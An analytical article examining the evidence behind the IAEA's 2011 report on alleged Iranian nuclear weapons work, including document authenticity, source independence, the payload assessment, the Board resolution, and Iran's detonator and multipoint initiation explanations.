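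Sandia's finding that the missile plans would not have worked is consistent with the documents being either genuine or forged. Porter treated it as a reason for suspicion, but according to the documents, engineers went through at least 14 versions of the payload chamber, and unfinished designs often fail. A skilled forger might have produced something better, or might have copied the faults of a real project. The simulation results are therefore better evidence of how far Iran had got, if the papers are genuine, than of who wrote them.

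Iran's position also had a weakness. Iran said that the documents were forged, but according to the Agency's September 2008 report, it also said that the activities in them were not nuclear and that the missile studies concerned only conventional weapons. If a forger had invented the activities, they could not also have been real conventional work. Both claims could be true of different parts of the file, for instance if someone had added a nuclear purpose to papers from a real missile programme, so the Agency asked Iran to separate the true parts from the false ones.

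### Operation Merlin

A CIA operation from 2000 became another reason for suspicion in 2015. The CIA had used a Russian émigré scientist to deliver flawed plans for a firing set, the component that triggers a nuclear weapon's detonators, to Iran's mission in Vienna. The journalist James Risen revealed the scheme, Operation Merlin, in his 2006 book State of War. More details emerged in January 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the secret. The next month Bloomberg reported, citing two diplomats, that the Agency would probably review the intelligence it had received on Iran.

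Merlin was designed to mislead Iranian engineers. Inspectors might later have found such plans in Iran and mistaken them for Iranian work, or heard of them from a government that did not know their origin. The alleged studies documents, if genuine, went the other way, from Iran to a foreign intelligence service. Many were working papers in Farsi about Iranian facilities and an Iranian missile, and Merlin does not show that the CIA wrote them.

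The Merlin operation shows that a government might plant false nuclear documents. The CIA had produced some for use in Iran, and according to Iran, the US government was the source of almost everything in the file. The IAEA did not discuss Merlin in its final assessment that December. To rule out this kind of contamination, it would have needed the CIA to tell it exactly what the false plans contained, so that its staff could look for the same drawings and errors in their files.

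### Papers dated after the halt

Some of the documents carry dates that seem too late. Member States told the Agency that senior Iranian officials had ordered an abrupt end to the AMAD Plan in late 2003. Yet the report on detonator tests in the list of May 2008 is dated January–February 2004, and two of the missile reports, on assembling the payload and on the system controlling its explosion, are dated December 2003–January 2004. (These ranges probably stand for single months of the Iranian calendar, which begin around the 20th of ours.)

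According to the annex, which cites the same information from Member States, staff stayed on after the halt to record what their projects had achieved, and workers then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. A report that analyses earlier test results is what one would expect from people closing down a project. Assembly instructions fit this account too, although engineers who meant to carry on would also have written them.

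However, the explanation came from governments, as the documents did, and the Agency does not describe any independent evidence for it. The documents' dates give little support to the forgery theory. The Agency learned of the documents in 2005, more than two years before American intelligence agencies announced their conclusion that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. A forger who wanted to accuse Iran of an active programme in 2005 could have chosen later dates, though one who was working in 2004, or who wanted to stay close to a genuine set of files, might have chosen these.

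### The green salt flowsheet and the letter to Kimia Maadan

Even a small part of the file, the green salt project, was difficult to settle. Green salt is uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product that uranium plants can turn into uranium hexafluoride for enrichment or reduce to uranium metal. The allegation was that Iran had planned to make it in secret. Making green salt was not suspicious in itself, because Iran had a declared programme for processing uranium.

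The Agency read the documents as showing that the process in the flowsheet was Project 5.13, part of a larger Project 5 that was to provide uranium for an undisclosed enrichment programme. The enriched product would then be made into metal for the new warhead in Project 111, the missile work. Several Member States told the Agency that a private company, Kimia Maadan, had served as a cover for the chemical engineering. The company also helped to buy goods for Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation, so it had legitimate reasons to deal with engineering firms.

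A copy of a letter that an engineering firm sent to Kimia Maadan in May 2003 connected the company with people in the alleged studies. The letter itself had nothing to do with green salt, but handwritten notes on the copy mentioned people who appear in other documents as participants in those studies.

Iran then produced the original letter, which had no notes on it. Soltanieh told Porter that he had shown it in Tehran in January 2008 to an Agency team under Herman Nackaerts, a senior safeguards official, and that Nackaerts had accepted it as genuine. The dates are not entirely clear, because in August 2008 the Agency was still asking to see originals of letters and contracts involving Kimia Maadan, to resolve inconsistencies in a supporting document from Iran. But the Agency confirmed in its August 2009 report that it had seen the original of the annotated letter.

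Each side thought this helped its case. The Agency said the original demonstrated "a direct link between the relevant documentation and Iran". Porter accused it of confusing a harmless letter with an incriminating copy. The Agency was partly right. The letter was real, so whoever supplied the copy, or an earlier source, had obtained private correspondence from inside Iran, and outsiders could not have invented the whole file from public information. But this does not show who wrote the notes. Someone with the genuine letter could have added a few names to a scan, and using a real letter would have made the forgery very convincing.

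The Agency official offered Porter two explanations for the clean original that did not involve forgery by the suppliers. Iran might have covered the notes with correction fluid, or the sender might have kept a second original on which someone later wrote. Correction fluid should have left traces that an examiner could find. Porter pointed out that the Agency could have asked the engineering firm whether it had kept a second original, and the official gave no sign that the Agency had asked. More simply, somebody at Kimia Maadan or the Defence Ministry could have written on an ordinary photocopy, leaving the original clean.

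Interviews might have settled who wrote the notes. In August 2008 the Agency asked to meet people named in the documentation, but Iran had not agreed by the time the Agency reported in September. The Agency could perhaps also have compared their handwriting with the notes. The states that supplied the documentation would not let Iran have the annotated copy. The Agency therefore lacked the interviews, and Iran the copy, that each needed for a proper test, and the authorship of the notes remained in dispute.

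The public evidence linking green salt to the warhead was even weaker. The Agency finally became convinced that Projects 5 and 111 belonged together because of documents it had seen but did not hold. Its analysts could not return to them freely, send them to an outside laboratory or show them to Iran. A reader of the annex has to trust both the Secretariat's reading of the documents and the supplier's honesty.

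In its final assessment in 2015, the IAEA weakened the allegation but did not withdraw it. It judged the process design to be "technically flawed" and of low quality compared with what Iran had available in its declared programme. According to the information the Agency had received, the work had not reached an advanced stage, and preliminary steps had used substitute materials instead of uranium. A secret plant would also have had little uranium to process. The Gchine mine, which the Agency had regarded as a possible source of undeclared uranium, could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. The Agency found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond the activities that Iran had already admitted after the fact.

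The flaws in the design may suggest forgery, because Iran's own atomic energy organisation had a good process and it is unclear why Iran would commission a bad one. But a secret project that avoided the organisation's specialists might well have ended up with inferior work from a contractor. The Agency did not choose between these explanations or say whether the flowsheet was authentic. It established that, if Iran did plan a secret green salt plant, the plan was poor and had not got far.

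### The missile papers and the workshops

The documents on Project 111 were the most extensive in the file. According to them, six engineering groups worked in 2002 and 2003 on fitting a new spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab 3. The engineers used commercial software to model how each version of the payload chamber would withstand the stresses of launch and flight. They considered shaking and stressing a prototype to see whether it would survive, and made limited preparations for assembling the parts. They also worked on a firing system to explode the payload in the air above a target or when it hit the ground. Iran dismissed the material on the firing system as "an animation game".

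The Agency tried to identify the payload with the help of experts from Member States that had not supplied the information, a sensible precaution against suppliers interpreting their own evidence. The experts compared the documents with six possibilities: a nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional explosive warhead, an electromagnetic pulse device, and a satellite. The criteria included the payload's size and mass, the high-voltage equipment, the number of detonators, the explosion in the air and the absence of any mechanism for releasing the contents. The experts concluded that they could rule out every non-nuclear payload that might also be set to explode in the air, such as a chemical weapon.

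At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. This concession shifted the argument from what the documents meant to whether they were genuine. But the experts' conclusion depended partly on treating the file as a single package. One of their criteria was the sketch of the deep shaft, which came from the papers on explosives, not from the missile project. Elsewhere in the annex, the Secretariat wrote more carefully that the work described under Project 111 might be relevant to a non-nuclear payload but was "highly relevant to a nuclear weapon programme".

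The missile papers also named workshops where technicians had supposedly made prototype parts, a claim inspectors could check on the ground. In August 2008 the Agency asked to visit three of these workshops, which it described as civilian. Iran refused for years, even though the visits did not involve a missile base and would not have been very intrusive.

Iran finally gave way under the Road-map in 2015. On 30 September it showed the Agency a short video of each of the three workshops. Two were still operating, and Iran said it had filmed inside them. The third had gone out of business, and Iran had filmed it only from outside. On 15 October Agency staff visited the two open workshops and concluded that they were the ones described in the documents and that their features and capabilities matched the descriptions.

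This was better evidence than the names of prominent officials. Whoever wrote the papers knew about particular small workshops and what they could make, which would have been hard to learn from telephone directories and scientific journals. But an intelligence service with agents in Iran might have known this too, so the visits did not exclude forgery. They also could not show what the workshops had made more than a decade earlier. A workshop that can make a model of a warhead part can usually make many other things, and the Agency did not report finding any drawings, parts or records from Project 111.

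Since 2011, the Agency had received no new information about the firing system, and none about the missile project except on the workshops. In its final assessment, it did not repeat that forgery was unlikely, but it did not accept Iran's charge either. Outsiders had no large collection of purported Iranian originals to compare with these files until 2018, when Israel announced that it had taken an archive from Tehran.

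## How the 2011 annex described and graded its sources

When the annex came out, the Agency had known of the alleged studies documentation for six years. Its safeguards staff had written a long assessment of the weapons allegations by 2009, but ElBaradei did not issue it. The annex Amano published in 2011 also drew on information about later years. The Secretariat used five of its paragraphs to explain why it believed the information it had received, and these are the best public guide to how it judged intelligence on Iran.

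### The unpublished draft

One version of the 2009 draft ran to 67 pages. Agency experts, including a nuclear weapons specialist, wrote it to assess the records they had of work done in 2004 and earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published parts of the draft in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) and stressed that it was a working document the experts might still revise.

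According to Porter's 2009 article in Common Dreams, the Safeguards Department, then under Olli Heinonen, had wanted since September 2008 to publish the draft as an annex to one of the Director General's regular reports. ElBaradei and the Agency's department for external relations and policy opposed this. Some officials wanted the Agency to state openly that it could not affirm the documents' authenticity. An August 2009 Associated Press story, carried by the news site Trend, described ElBaradei as anxious to avoid anything that would make Iran less cooperative or an American or Israeli attack more likely. Some of his senior aides still favoured publication.

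The United States, France, Israel and other members complained that ElBaradei was withholding a "secret annex", Jahn of the Associated Press reported in September 2009 after seeing the draft. ElBaradei (2009), in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, called the charge "politically motivated and totally baseless". He told the Board that it had received all relevant information that the Agency had "critically assessed" under its standard practices. The IAEA's short public statement, *Recent Media Report on Iran*, repeated the denial and added that the Agency had "no concrete proof" of a past or present nuclear weapons programme in Iran.

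ElBaradei's denial that he had withheld anything depended on the words "critically assessed". These words did not cover a draft that was still under review, so he could make the denial without releasing the draft. But as Director General he also had a large say in when a review was finished, and the Board could not tell whether a review was slow or being blocked.

The experts graded many of the judgements in their draft. They thought the new missile payload "quite likely to be nuclear". They thought it "highly likely" that a device one Member State called a "shock generator" was a multipoint initiation system, which sets off an explosive charge at many points at once. They thought it only "possible" that Iran knew what went inside the charge. Overall, they judged that Iran knew enough to design and build a workable implosion device, a bomb that uses explosives to squeeze its nuclear core.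 They did not believe that Iran could yet fit one to a missile with any confidence that it would work.

Porter pointed out that the overall judgement went further than its evidence supported. On the contents of the core, the published excerpts cite only the 15-page uranium metal document from the Khan network, which the experts only suspected was part of a larger package. ElBaradei therefore had some reason to hold the draft back, whatever his other motives. In 2011 the Secretariat left out any judgement of whether Iran could build a bomb. It also left out most of the words expressing probability, which could have helped readers tell the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

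### Amano's decision

Amano took a firmer line from the start. In his first report on Iran, in February 2010, he raised the fear that Iran might be working on a nuclear-armed missile at that time, according to Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*. Hibbs, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Atomic Dreams* (2011) that in the first half of 2011 Western members of the Board urged Amano to adopt a plan for three long-running cases: Syria, North Korea and Iran. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June, which left the Agency free to concentrate on Iran.

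Amano gave a different reason for publishing. He told the Board on 17 November that over the previous three years the Agency had obtained information that "gives us a fuller picture", according to Scoop's *UN Seeks Visit To Clarify Nature Of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2011). The annex does contain claims about 2008 and later, which the experts could not have covered because they studied records from 2004 and earlier.

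Amano's critics had another explanation. In October 2009, after his election but before he took office, the US mission in Vienna sent Washington a cable about its conversations with him. WikiLeaks released it in late 2010. The New Statesman (2011) quoted the cable's description of Amano as "solidly in the US court on every key strategic decision", including the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme. According to the cable, he had also reminded the ambassador that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which "correctly required him to be fair-minded and independent". Amano would not comment on the cable but maintained that his investigation of Iran was factual and objective, according to Fox News. Hibbs also defended him, writing that the report was "not motivated by realpolitik" but by a wish to keep attention on a programme that the Agency could not certify as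 peaceful.

The cable is an American diplomat's account of a private conversation, and diplomats like to report success. It also can't explain why the Agency believed the allegations, because the safeguards staff had wanted to publish a similar case before Amano arrived. It is more relevant to his willingness to overrule the objections that had stopped ElBaradei. The cable still did damage, because Amano was about to ask governments to trust his staff's judgement of evidence those governments could not see, and it gave doubters a reason to refuse.

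Russia and China asked Amano to let Iran reply before he published the report, according to an Iranian state news agency report carried by Trend. On 30 October 2011 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested that the Agency's safeguards chief, Herman Nackaerts, visit Iran "to remove ambiguities, if any". Amano answered on 2 November that he was ready to send Nackaerts to discuss the issues in the forthcoming report, then issued it six days later. He would have lost little by waiting for one more visit. But the Agency had written to Iran about the newer information a year earlier, after failing to get Iran to discuss it.

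### Five paragraphs on credibility

In Section B of the annex, the IAEA divided its information into three groups. The first was the alleged studies documentation. The Secretariat pointed to the documentation's size and complexity, and to letters in it of the kind people write in the day-to-day running of a formal programme.

The second group came from "more than ten Member States". It included procurement information, financial records, records of foreign travel by people allegedly involved in the work, health and safety documents, and papers on manufacturing certain explosive parts. The Secretariat wrote that this material "reinforces and tends to corroborate" the alleged studies and also covers activities well beyond them.

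The Agency had gathered the third group itself, from scientific publications, satellite images, inspections and Iran's answers. Its staff had also spoken to several people who had taken part in relevant activities, including a leading figure in the Khan network.

The Secretariat described its checks only briefly. It reported what it had asked the main supplier and left out the answers, so readers can see that the Agency was careful but not whether its checks found anything. It mentioned no forensic questions about the other governments' information.

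The Secretariat's main test was whether the three groups were consistent in technical content, in the people and organisations they named, and in dates. This is a sensible way to find errors. If one government's travel records showed an engineer abroad on a day when another government's papers showed him running a test in Iran, at least one of them would be wrong. False reports from unconnected sources would probably contain many such contradictions.

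The Secretariat also took Iran's conduct into account. It complained that Iran's answers were slow, vague and sometimes contradictory, and that Iran had completely cleared a site in Tehran, Lavisan-Shian, in late 2003 and early 2004. It noted that Iran had repeatedly admitted to parts of its nuclear programme only after the fact. It said this conduct had "tended to increase the Agency's concerns". One would expect such behaviour from a government hiding a weapons project, but also from one protecting conventional military secrets, so it is weak evidence for any particular allegation.

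From these considerations and its general knowledge of Iran's programme, the Secretariat concluded that the information was "overall, credible". It also called the information "overall consistent" in the annex, but only "consistent" in the main report. The difference is small, but "overall consistent" suggests that the staff had found some inconsistencies, which they did not list.

The verdict covers the information as a whole, so it could be right even if several items were wrong. The Secretariat did not grade the items individually, so readers could not tell from the annex which ones those might be. It also gave no probability for the verdict. "Credible" can mean that something deserves an answer or that it is very likely true, and governments could choose the meaning that suited them. The annex does not list which states supplied what, so a diplomat could not discount the claims of a government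 with a grudge against Iran.

The annex comes close to giving a grade in one part. The Secretariat believed that it had a "good understanding" of Iranian activities before the end of 2003, but acknowledged that it understood later years less well because it had less information.

### Who supplied each claim

The Secretariat did not grade its items, but it gave some kind of source for most of them. The table sorts these attributions by area.

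| Area | Source of the main claims | Other support that the Secretariat cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management structure | Member States; one state for a move in 2011 | Iran's confirmation that a research centre had existed |
| 2. Procurement | Several Member States | Purchases that the Agency had uncovered itself |
| 3. Nuclear material | Alleged studies; Member States; one state for uranium recovery experiments | Direct examination of that one state's information |
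| 4. Nuclear components | One state | A document that Iran admitted receiving; computer files and an interview from the Khan network |
| 5. Detonators | Alleged studies | Iran's own account; two conference papers |
| 6. Initiation of explosives | One state; two states for work after 2003 | Confirmation that the design concept exists; a meeting with a foreign expert |
| 7. Hydrodynamic experiments | Member States | Direct examination of some items; satellite images; a publication by the same expert |
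| 8. Modelling | Two states for studies in 2008–2009; single states for earlier contacts | Sight of the models and results; Iranian scientific papers |
| 9. Neutron initiator | One state for the capsules; another for possible experiments | Consistency with a design allegedly from the Khan network |
| 10. Conducting a test | The supplier of the alleged studies | Another state's comparison with real nuclear tests |
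| 11. Missile integration | Alleged studies | Matching dimensions in information from Member States |
| 12. Firing system | Alleged studies | An assessment of the payload with outside experts |

The phrase "more than ten Member States" is accurate for the annex as a whole but misleading for most of its individual claims, which came from one or two states. This matters most for the years after 2003. Slavin (2011), a journalist who read the report on the day it appeared, called the sourcing for this period "thin". She noted that only one unnamed government supplied the claim about work on a neutron initiator after 2004, and only two supplied the claim about computer modelling in 2008 and 2009.

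The annex's wording varies with the source, but not consistently. For some claims from a single state, such as those about the neutron experiments and the preparations for a test, the Secretariat wrote that Iran "may have" done something. For others it was blunter, writing that one state's information "indicates that Iran made progress" in recovering uranium from fluoride compounds. It also used "indicates" for information from "Member States" in general, so readers cannot judge the quality of the evidence from that verb.

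The passages where the staff described seeing something for themselves are more useful. In three areas they wrote that they had been able to "examine directly" some of a government's information or had "seen" it, presumably meaning that they had looked at the material and not just heard a summary. This rules out some misunderstandings, such as those caused by a careless briefing or a bad translation, but it does not rule out forgery when there is nothing genuine for comparison.

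The strongest words in the annex are "confirm" and "verify", which the Secretariat usually applied to a narrower fact than the one in dispute. In the section on explosives, it had been able to "confirm independently" that a certain design for multipoint initiation existed and which country it came from, but not that Iran used the design. It had also "been able to verify through three separate routes", one of them the expert himself, that a foreign expert was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. It claimed only "strong indications" of what he had helped Iran to build. In the section on hydrodynamic experiments, it confirmed when a large steel cylinder was built and some of its features, but did not claim to have confirmed what Iran did with it.

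These confirmations are still useful, because a forger or a careless analyst might have got the expert's dates wrong, which would have cast doubt on the allegation. But a hostile intelligence service could also build a false story around true facts like these. A reader who sees "confirmed" several times on one page may easily assume that the allegation next to it was confirmed too.

Open sources support the annex in a similar way. The staff found Iranian papers on modelling how neutrons move and how explosives detonate, but acknowledged that researchers commonly do such work for reactors or conventional weapons. The papers show that Iran had people with the right skills, which nobody seriously doubted.

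### The payload matrix

The Secretariat did use a scale in one place in the annex. Attachment 2, a chart that Agency staff first showed to Member States at a technical briefing in February 2008, gives the results of the assessment of the new payload for the Shahab 3 missile. The staff rated each of six candidate payloads as likely, possible, unlikely or impossible.

They used six features described in the documents, including an explosion in the air below 3,000 feet, the lack of any release mechanism or antenna, and the deep shaft in the test sketch. They then rated the "total package taken as a whole".

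This is inference by elimination. A biological or chemical warhead has to release its contents, so the lack of a release mechanism counts against both. The need to leave its container and communicate counts against a satellite. A conventional warhead has little use for a deep shaft, and if it exploded high in the air, most of its force would not reach the ground. Hobbs, a physicist at King's College London, put the planned height at more than 600 metres and compared it with the Hiroshima bomb, which exploded at 580 metres. He thought a burst at that height strongly implied a nuclear payload.

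The method depends on having the right list of candidates. If Iran had been designing something the staff had not thought of, or a test object never meant to be a weapon, elimination would still have left "nuclear" as the best of the six. The method also assumes that the features belong together, but the shaft came from the papers on explosives. Without the shaft, the case against a conventional warhead would be weaker but still fair, resting mainly on the planned height, the high voltage and the number of detonators.

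The annex's ratings apply to what the documents meant, not to whether they were true. The staff could rate a nuclear payload as likely, given the papers, without a view on who had written them. The Secretariat published no scale for rating whether the documents were true, which is harder to judge.

### How independent the sources were

The Secretariat described its evidence as coming from "a wide variety of independent sources". Whether they were independent matters, because agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed.

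A made-up calculation shows how much. Suppose that a report of a secret experiment is three times as likely to reach the Agency if the experiment took place as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after hearing the report are the odds beforehand multiplied by three. If ten reports arrive and each comes from a separate origin, the multiplications pile up:

odds after = odds before × 3¹⁰ = odds before × 59,049

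If all ten trace back to one informant, they count as a single report and raise the odds only by a factor of 3.

Suppose, for illustration, that the staff initially put the odds of the claim being true at 1 to 100, and that each independent report tripled those odds. The Agency published no figures like these. Ten independent reports would raise the odds to about 590 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.8 per cent. Ten repetitions of one report would raise them only to 3 to 100, or about 3 per cent. If the ten reports had three origins, the odds would rise 27-fold, to a probability of about 21 per cent. Counting the origins of the reports therefore matters more than counting the governments that supplied them.

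Intelligence services share what they find, so several can report the same information. According to the Common Dreams article, a senior Agency official told Porter that one organisation might have obtained the intelligence and passed it to others, which would explain why it seemed to come from "multiple sources". An account of the alleged studies published by the Institute for Science and International Security shows how this could happen. Intelligence officials had told the Institute that German intelligence recruited an Iranian, that he gave electronic records to his wife shortly before his arrest, and that she handed them to the US authorities in Turkey. If that is right, the German and US governments could each have told the Agency in good faith what they had learned from the same man, and a count of governments would have treated him as two sources.

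The Agency's papers are inconsistent about how many states supplied the documents on the alleged studies. In May 2008 ElBaradei attributed them to "several Member States", but in the annex the Secretariat attributed them to one. The annex is also internally inconsistent. Its historical overview refers to "a Member State", but its passage on the payload refers to outside experts from states "other than those which had provided the information", which implies more than one supplier. The Secretariat did not explain the difference. Perhaps one government supplied the main collection and others sent copies or related papers.

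This affects one of the annex's best arguments. One state's account of a large explosive experiment in 2003 gave dimensions that fitted the missile payload in the alleged studies. The same state had also supplied information on the multipoint design, which a footnote traces to one of the papers on ElBaradei's list of May 2008. If a single government supplied all the alleged studies, as the overview implies, then the matching figures both came from that government. The match may be much stronger evidence if there were several suppliers, because the figures could then have come from separate governments, but a reader of the annex cannot tell how many there were.

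Even when sources are independent, governments choose which findings to share. An intelligence service that looked for a weapons project and found nothing had little reason to tell the Agency, so the Agency would mostly have heard from services that found something. Ten independent reports would then deserve less weight than the simple multiplication gives them.

Still, the annex drew on more than one informant's story. Its evidence included financial records, travel records and purchase orders, which are unlikely to have all come from a file of engineering reports. The Agency had uncovered some purchases itself, and Iran, which had no motive to help the case against it, had confirmed several names, places and organisations. The claim that bodies linked to the military were buying useful equipment probably had quite independent sources. But the claim that Iran had modelled a bomb's core in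 2008 came from two unnamed governments, which might have been reading the same report. The Secretariat could have reduced this doubt by asking each government where its information came from and publishing only the number of separate origins for each claim. That would have named nobody, although if a claim had only one or two origins, the number might still have helped Iran work out where to look for a spy.

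### The Board's resolution

The report went to the Board and the Security Council on 8 November as a restricted document, which the Agency could not release without the Board's agreement (IAEA, 2011). It reached the press almost at once. Nackaerts gave Member States a technical briefing on 11 November, and the Board met on 17 and 18 November.

The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution by 32 votes to 2, with one abstention. The U.S. Department of State's *Iran IAEA Resolution Passes* (2015), an internal message that the department later released, lists Russia, China, India, Brazil and Egypt among those in favour. RFE/RL reported that Cuba and Ecuador voted against it and Indonesia abstained.

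Voting for the resolution committed these governments to less than the size of the majority suggests. In the version in USIP's *New Resolution on Iran and U.S. Reaction* (2011), the Board expressed "deep and increasing concern about the unresolved issues" and called on Iran and the Agency to intensify their dialogue. It treated the possible military dimensions as something for Iran to clarify, so a government could vote for the resolution while doubting much of the evidence. The Board released the report to the public the same day.

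Western governments went further than the annex in describing what it contained. In Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA on the Application of Safeguards* (2011), the American delegation told the Board that the Agency had judged the broad array of information "not likely to have been the result of forgery or fabrication". The Secretariat had written those words only about the documents on the missile project, not about everything that more than ten states had sent. In *Statement by Secretary Clinton on IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran* (2011), Clinton claimed that Iran had pursued technologies and equipment "that could only be applied to a nuclear weapons program". The Secretariat considered some of the activities specific to nuclear weapons, but it had noted that the equipment on its procurement list had civilian uses.

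The United Nations' own news service made a similar error when its story on Scoop said Amano had announced credible information that Iran "is developing a nuclear weapon". UNifeed's *IAEA / IRAN REPORT WRAP* (2011) quotes him as saying only that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive ...". In the annex, the Secretariat also dated the structured programme to before the end of 2003. The single verdict of "overall, credible" made such errors easy because nobody had to check which grade applied to which claim.

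In *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran*, Heinonen (2011) welcomed the release of details he had once wanted to publish himself, but wrote that gaps remained in the Agency's knowledge. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Slavin that the report revealed no new locations or areas of experimentation.

Russia had tried to prevent publication. In October its foreign ministry warned that the report could block any chance of serious talks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Iran Report* (2011). The day after the report appeared, the ministry complained of "juggling of information" and recalled the false claims about Iraqi weapons (Iran Watch, *Press Release in Response to International Atomic Energy Agency Director General Yukiya*, 2011). It asked what tools the Secretariat had used to verify authenticity, and objected that the Secretariat wanted the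 Board to believe the conclusions "based solely on its words". The ministry was less fair in suggesting that the Agency had ignored Iran's offer of talks, since Amano had accepted a visit in principle. Nine days later, Russia voted for the resolution, which it had helped to draft with China, the United States and the three large West European powers.

South Africa also voted in favour, but with reservations. In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*, Minty aligned his country with the Non-Aligned Movement's statement and told the Board that the report contained "several uncertainties and doubts". He said some of the key allegations had come from "just one or two Member States". He wanted assurance about the testimony of a man from an illegal supply network, and suspected that governments had pressed the Secretariat to deliver its assessment before it was ready. He thought that the Agency,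 having published so much detail, could also have named the countries that supplied the information.

Naming the governments that supplied the intelligence would have let the Board judge their motives and check whether their reports had a common origin, but Minty did not address the risk that governments would then share less.

Iran called the vote a "historic mistake". On 21 November the United States adopted new sanctions on Iran's petrochemical, energy and financial sectors, and in January 2012 the European Union followed with an oil embargo, according to Hobbs.

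## Detonators and multipoint initiation: work Iran admitted and explained differently

Iran eventually admitted part of the allegation in two of the twelve areas. It told the Agency in 2008 that it had developed exploding bridgewire (EBW) detonators, and in 2015 that it had worked on multipoint initiation, but it insisted that neither had anything to do with nuclear weapons. After that, the dispute was mostly about the work's purpose, which inspectors found harder to check than whether the work had happened.

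### The detonators

An EBW detonator fires when a sudden pulse of current makes a thin wire explode. It is hard to set off by accident, which is useful to anyone who handles explosives. Its timing is also very precise, which matters in an implosion bomb because the explosives must squeeze the core evenly from all sides.

The alleged studies documents described Iranian work on such detonators in 2002 and 2003. Iran replied in 2008 that it had developed them for civilian and conventional military purposes, and that it had fired two or three within about a millionth of a second of each other. According to the IAEA's annex, Iran handed over a paper that two Iranian researchers had presented at a conference in 2005. The researchers had ties to an air defence company and to Malek Ashtar University, which the alleged head of the AMAD Plan later ran. Iran also supplied a short, undated document in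 Farsi, apparently the specifications for a detonator programme, and a foreign document showing a civilian use for firing several detonators at once.

The foreign document showed that somebody had a peaceful use for the technology, but Iran had not explained its own use. In the annex, the Secretariat accepted that non-nuclear uses existed, "albeit few", and called the work a matter of concern.

Iran discussed the detonators with the Agency again in April and May 2014. This was their first technical exchange on any of the suspected weapons work since 2008, according to The New Daily's *Iran addresses nuclear bomb allegations* (2014). Iran told the Agency that its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators for work with conventional explosives. It said that an industrial group connected to the ministry had done the preliminary work, and that further work from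 2002 had succeeded. This account is hard to reconcile with Iran's 2008 statement that it had mastered the technology before 2002.

Iran gave the IAEA a list of five explosives accidents to show why it had wanted safer detonators. Inspectors could test this explanation, because accidents that prompted the programme should have happened before it and involved detonators. The IAEA reported in its final assessment that the five accidents did not fit the period and were unrelated to the programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more. These were from the right period, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The IAEA published neither list, so outsiders cannot judge how well the other accidents on the second list supported Iran's account.

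A wish to avoid accidents explains why Iran chose this type of detonator, but not why it tested how closely several of them fired together. Iran attributed those tests to its oil and gas industry, which around 2007 had wanted EBW detonators for devices that cut through pipe deep in a well. It showed results from a few tests in which detonators had fired less than a microsecond apart. It said it had suspended the oil project in 2008 because of the Agency's interest in the detonators, and that work on single detonators for the industry had begun in 2013.

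After visiting Tehran in 2014, Amano called the oil and gas work "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices", according to the IAEA. But the industry's need for the detonators in 2007 cannot explain why Iran was developing them in 2002. Iran also showed a video of experiments that it linked to its aerospace industry. The Agency still noted in 2015 that Iran had not explained its alleged activities between 2000 and 2003.

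"In our view, this issue is closed now," Iran wrote in a note published by Iran Watch, and in June 2014 the head of its atomic energy organisation complained that the Agency would not close the matter, according to Common Dreams (2014). Amano wanted to assess the detonators together with the other outstanding issues, which was reasonable because the case depended on links between them. But Iran then had less reason to cooperate on any one question, since doing so could not resolve it.

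### Five pages in English

A detonator sets off an explosive at one point, and the blast spreads outwards. A multipoint initiation system can reshape the blast so that it converges on a bomb's core. The Agency's main evidence that Iran had worked on such a system was a document it had received from a Member State, the five-page English one on its May 2008 list. Nuclear-weapon states told the Agency that some known nuclear devices use this particular multipoint initiation concept.

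The same Member State reported that Iran had used the concept in at least one large experiment in 2003. Iran had allegedly set off a charge shaped like a hemispherical shell and recorded the result with optical fibres and a high-speed camera. Two Member States added that Iran had experimented with a smaller version after 2003, though for non-nuclear purposes.

In its 117-page reply of May 2008, Iran wrote that it could not understand the subject and had done nothing of the kind. It maintained this position when it met the IAEA in October and November 2014. *Amano's Move on Marivan* (Hibbs 2014) quotes an Iranian note from December 2014. In it, Iran called the documents "full of mistakes" and said the pronunciation of fake names in them pointed to forgery by a particular IAEA member state, which it did not name.

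Iran changed its account in 2015. It told the Agency that it had needed multipoint initiation for conventional military purposes since the mid-1990s and had started putting the project into operation in 2007. On 30 September it showed inspectors examples of a device it called a ring wave generator, apparently meant to improve conventional munitions. It had filled several with explosives and fired them. It also acknowledged studying a cylindrical arrangement for a military purpose it did not specify, but repeated that it had never worked on a spherical or hemispherical one.

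The change fell short of a confession. Iran said it had derived the ring wave generator from a design in information it gave the Agency in 2008, so it had disclosed something related at the time. But Iran had wanted this technology since the mid-1990s, so it would surely have understood a document about it.

By the end of 2015, Iran and the Agency disagreed mainly about the device's shape, but also about how the tests were measured. Iran maintained that it had tested the ring wave generator by trial and error, with few instruments and no specification to meet. In the alleged 2003 experiment, engineers had measured the blast in detail across the inside of the shell. Old test records might have settled both points, but the Agency did not report seeing any.

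### The foreign expert

The IAEA first mentioned foreign help in its September 2008 report, and gave Iran the details. In the annex it went much further, reporting "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop both the initiation system and the instruments for measuring the blast. A Member State had told the IAEA that the expert had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme.

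The Agency read the expert's publications and met him. It verified his stay in Iran through three sources, one of which was the expert himself, and did not publish the other two. In 2015 Iran confirmed that he had been there and gave dates, 1996 to 2001, close to the Agency's own. Iran's confirmation did not establish what he had done there. He left before the alleged experiment of 2003, so he could not have witnessed it.

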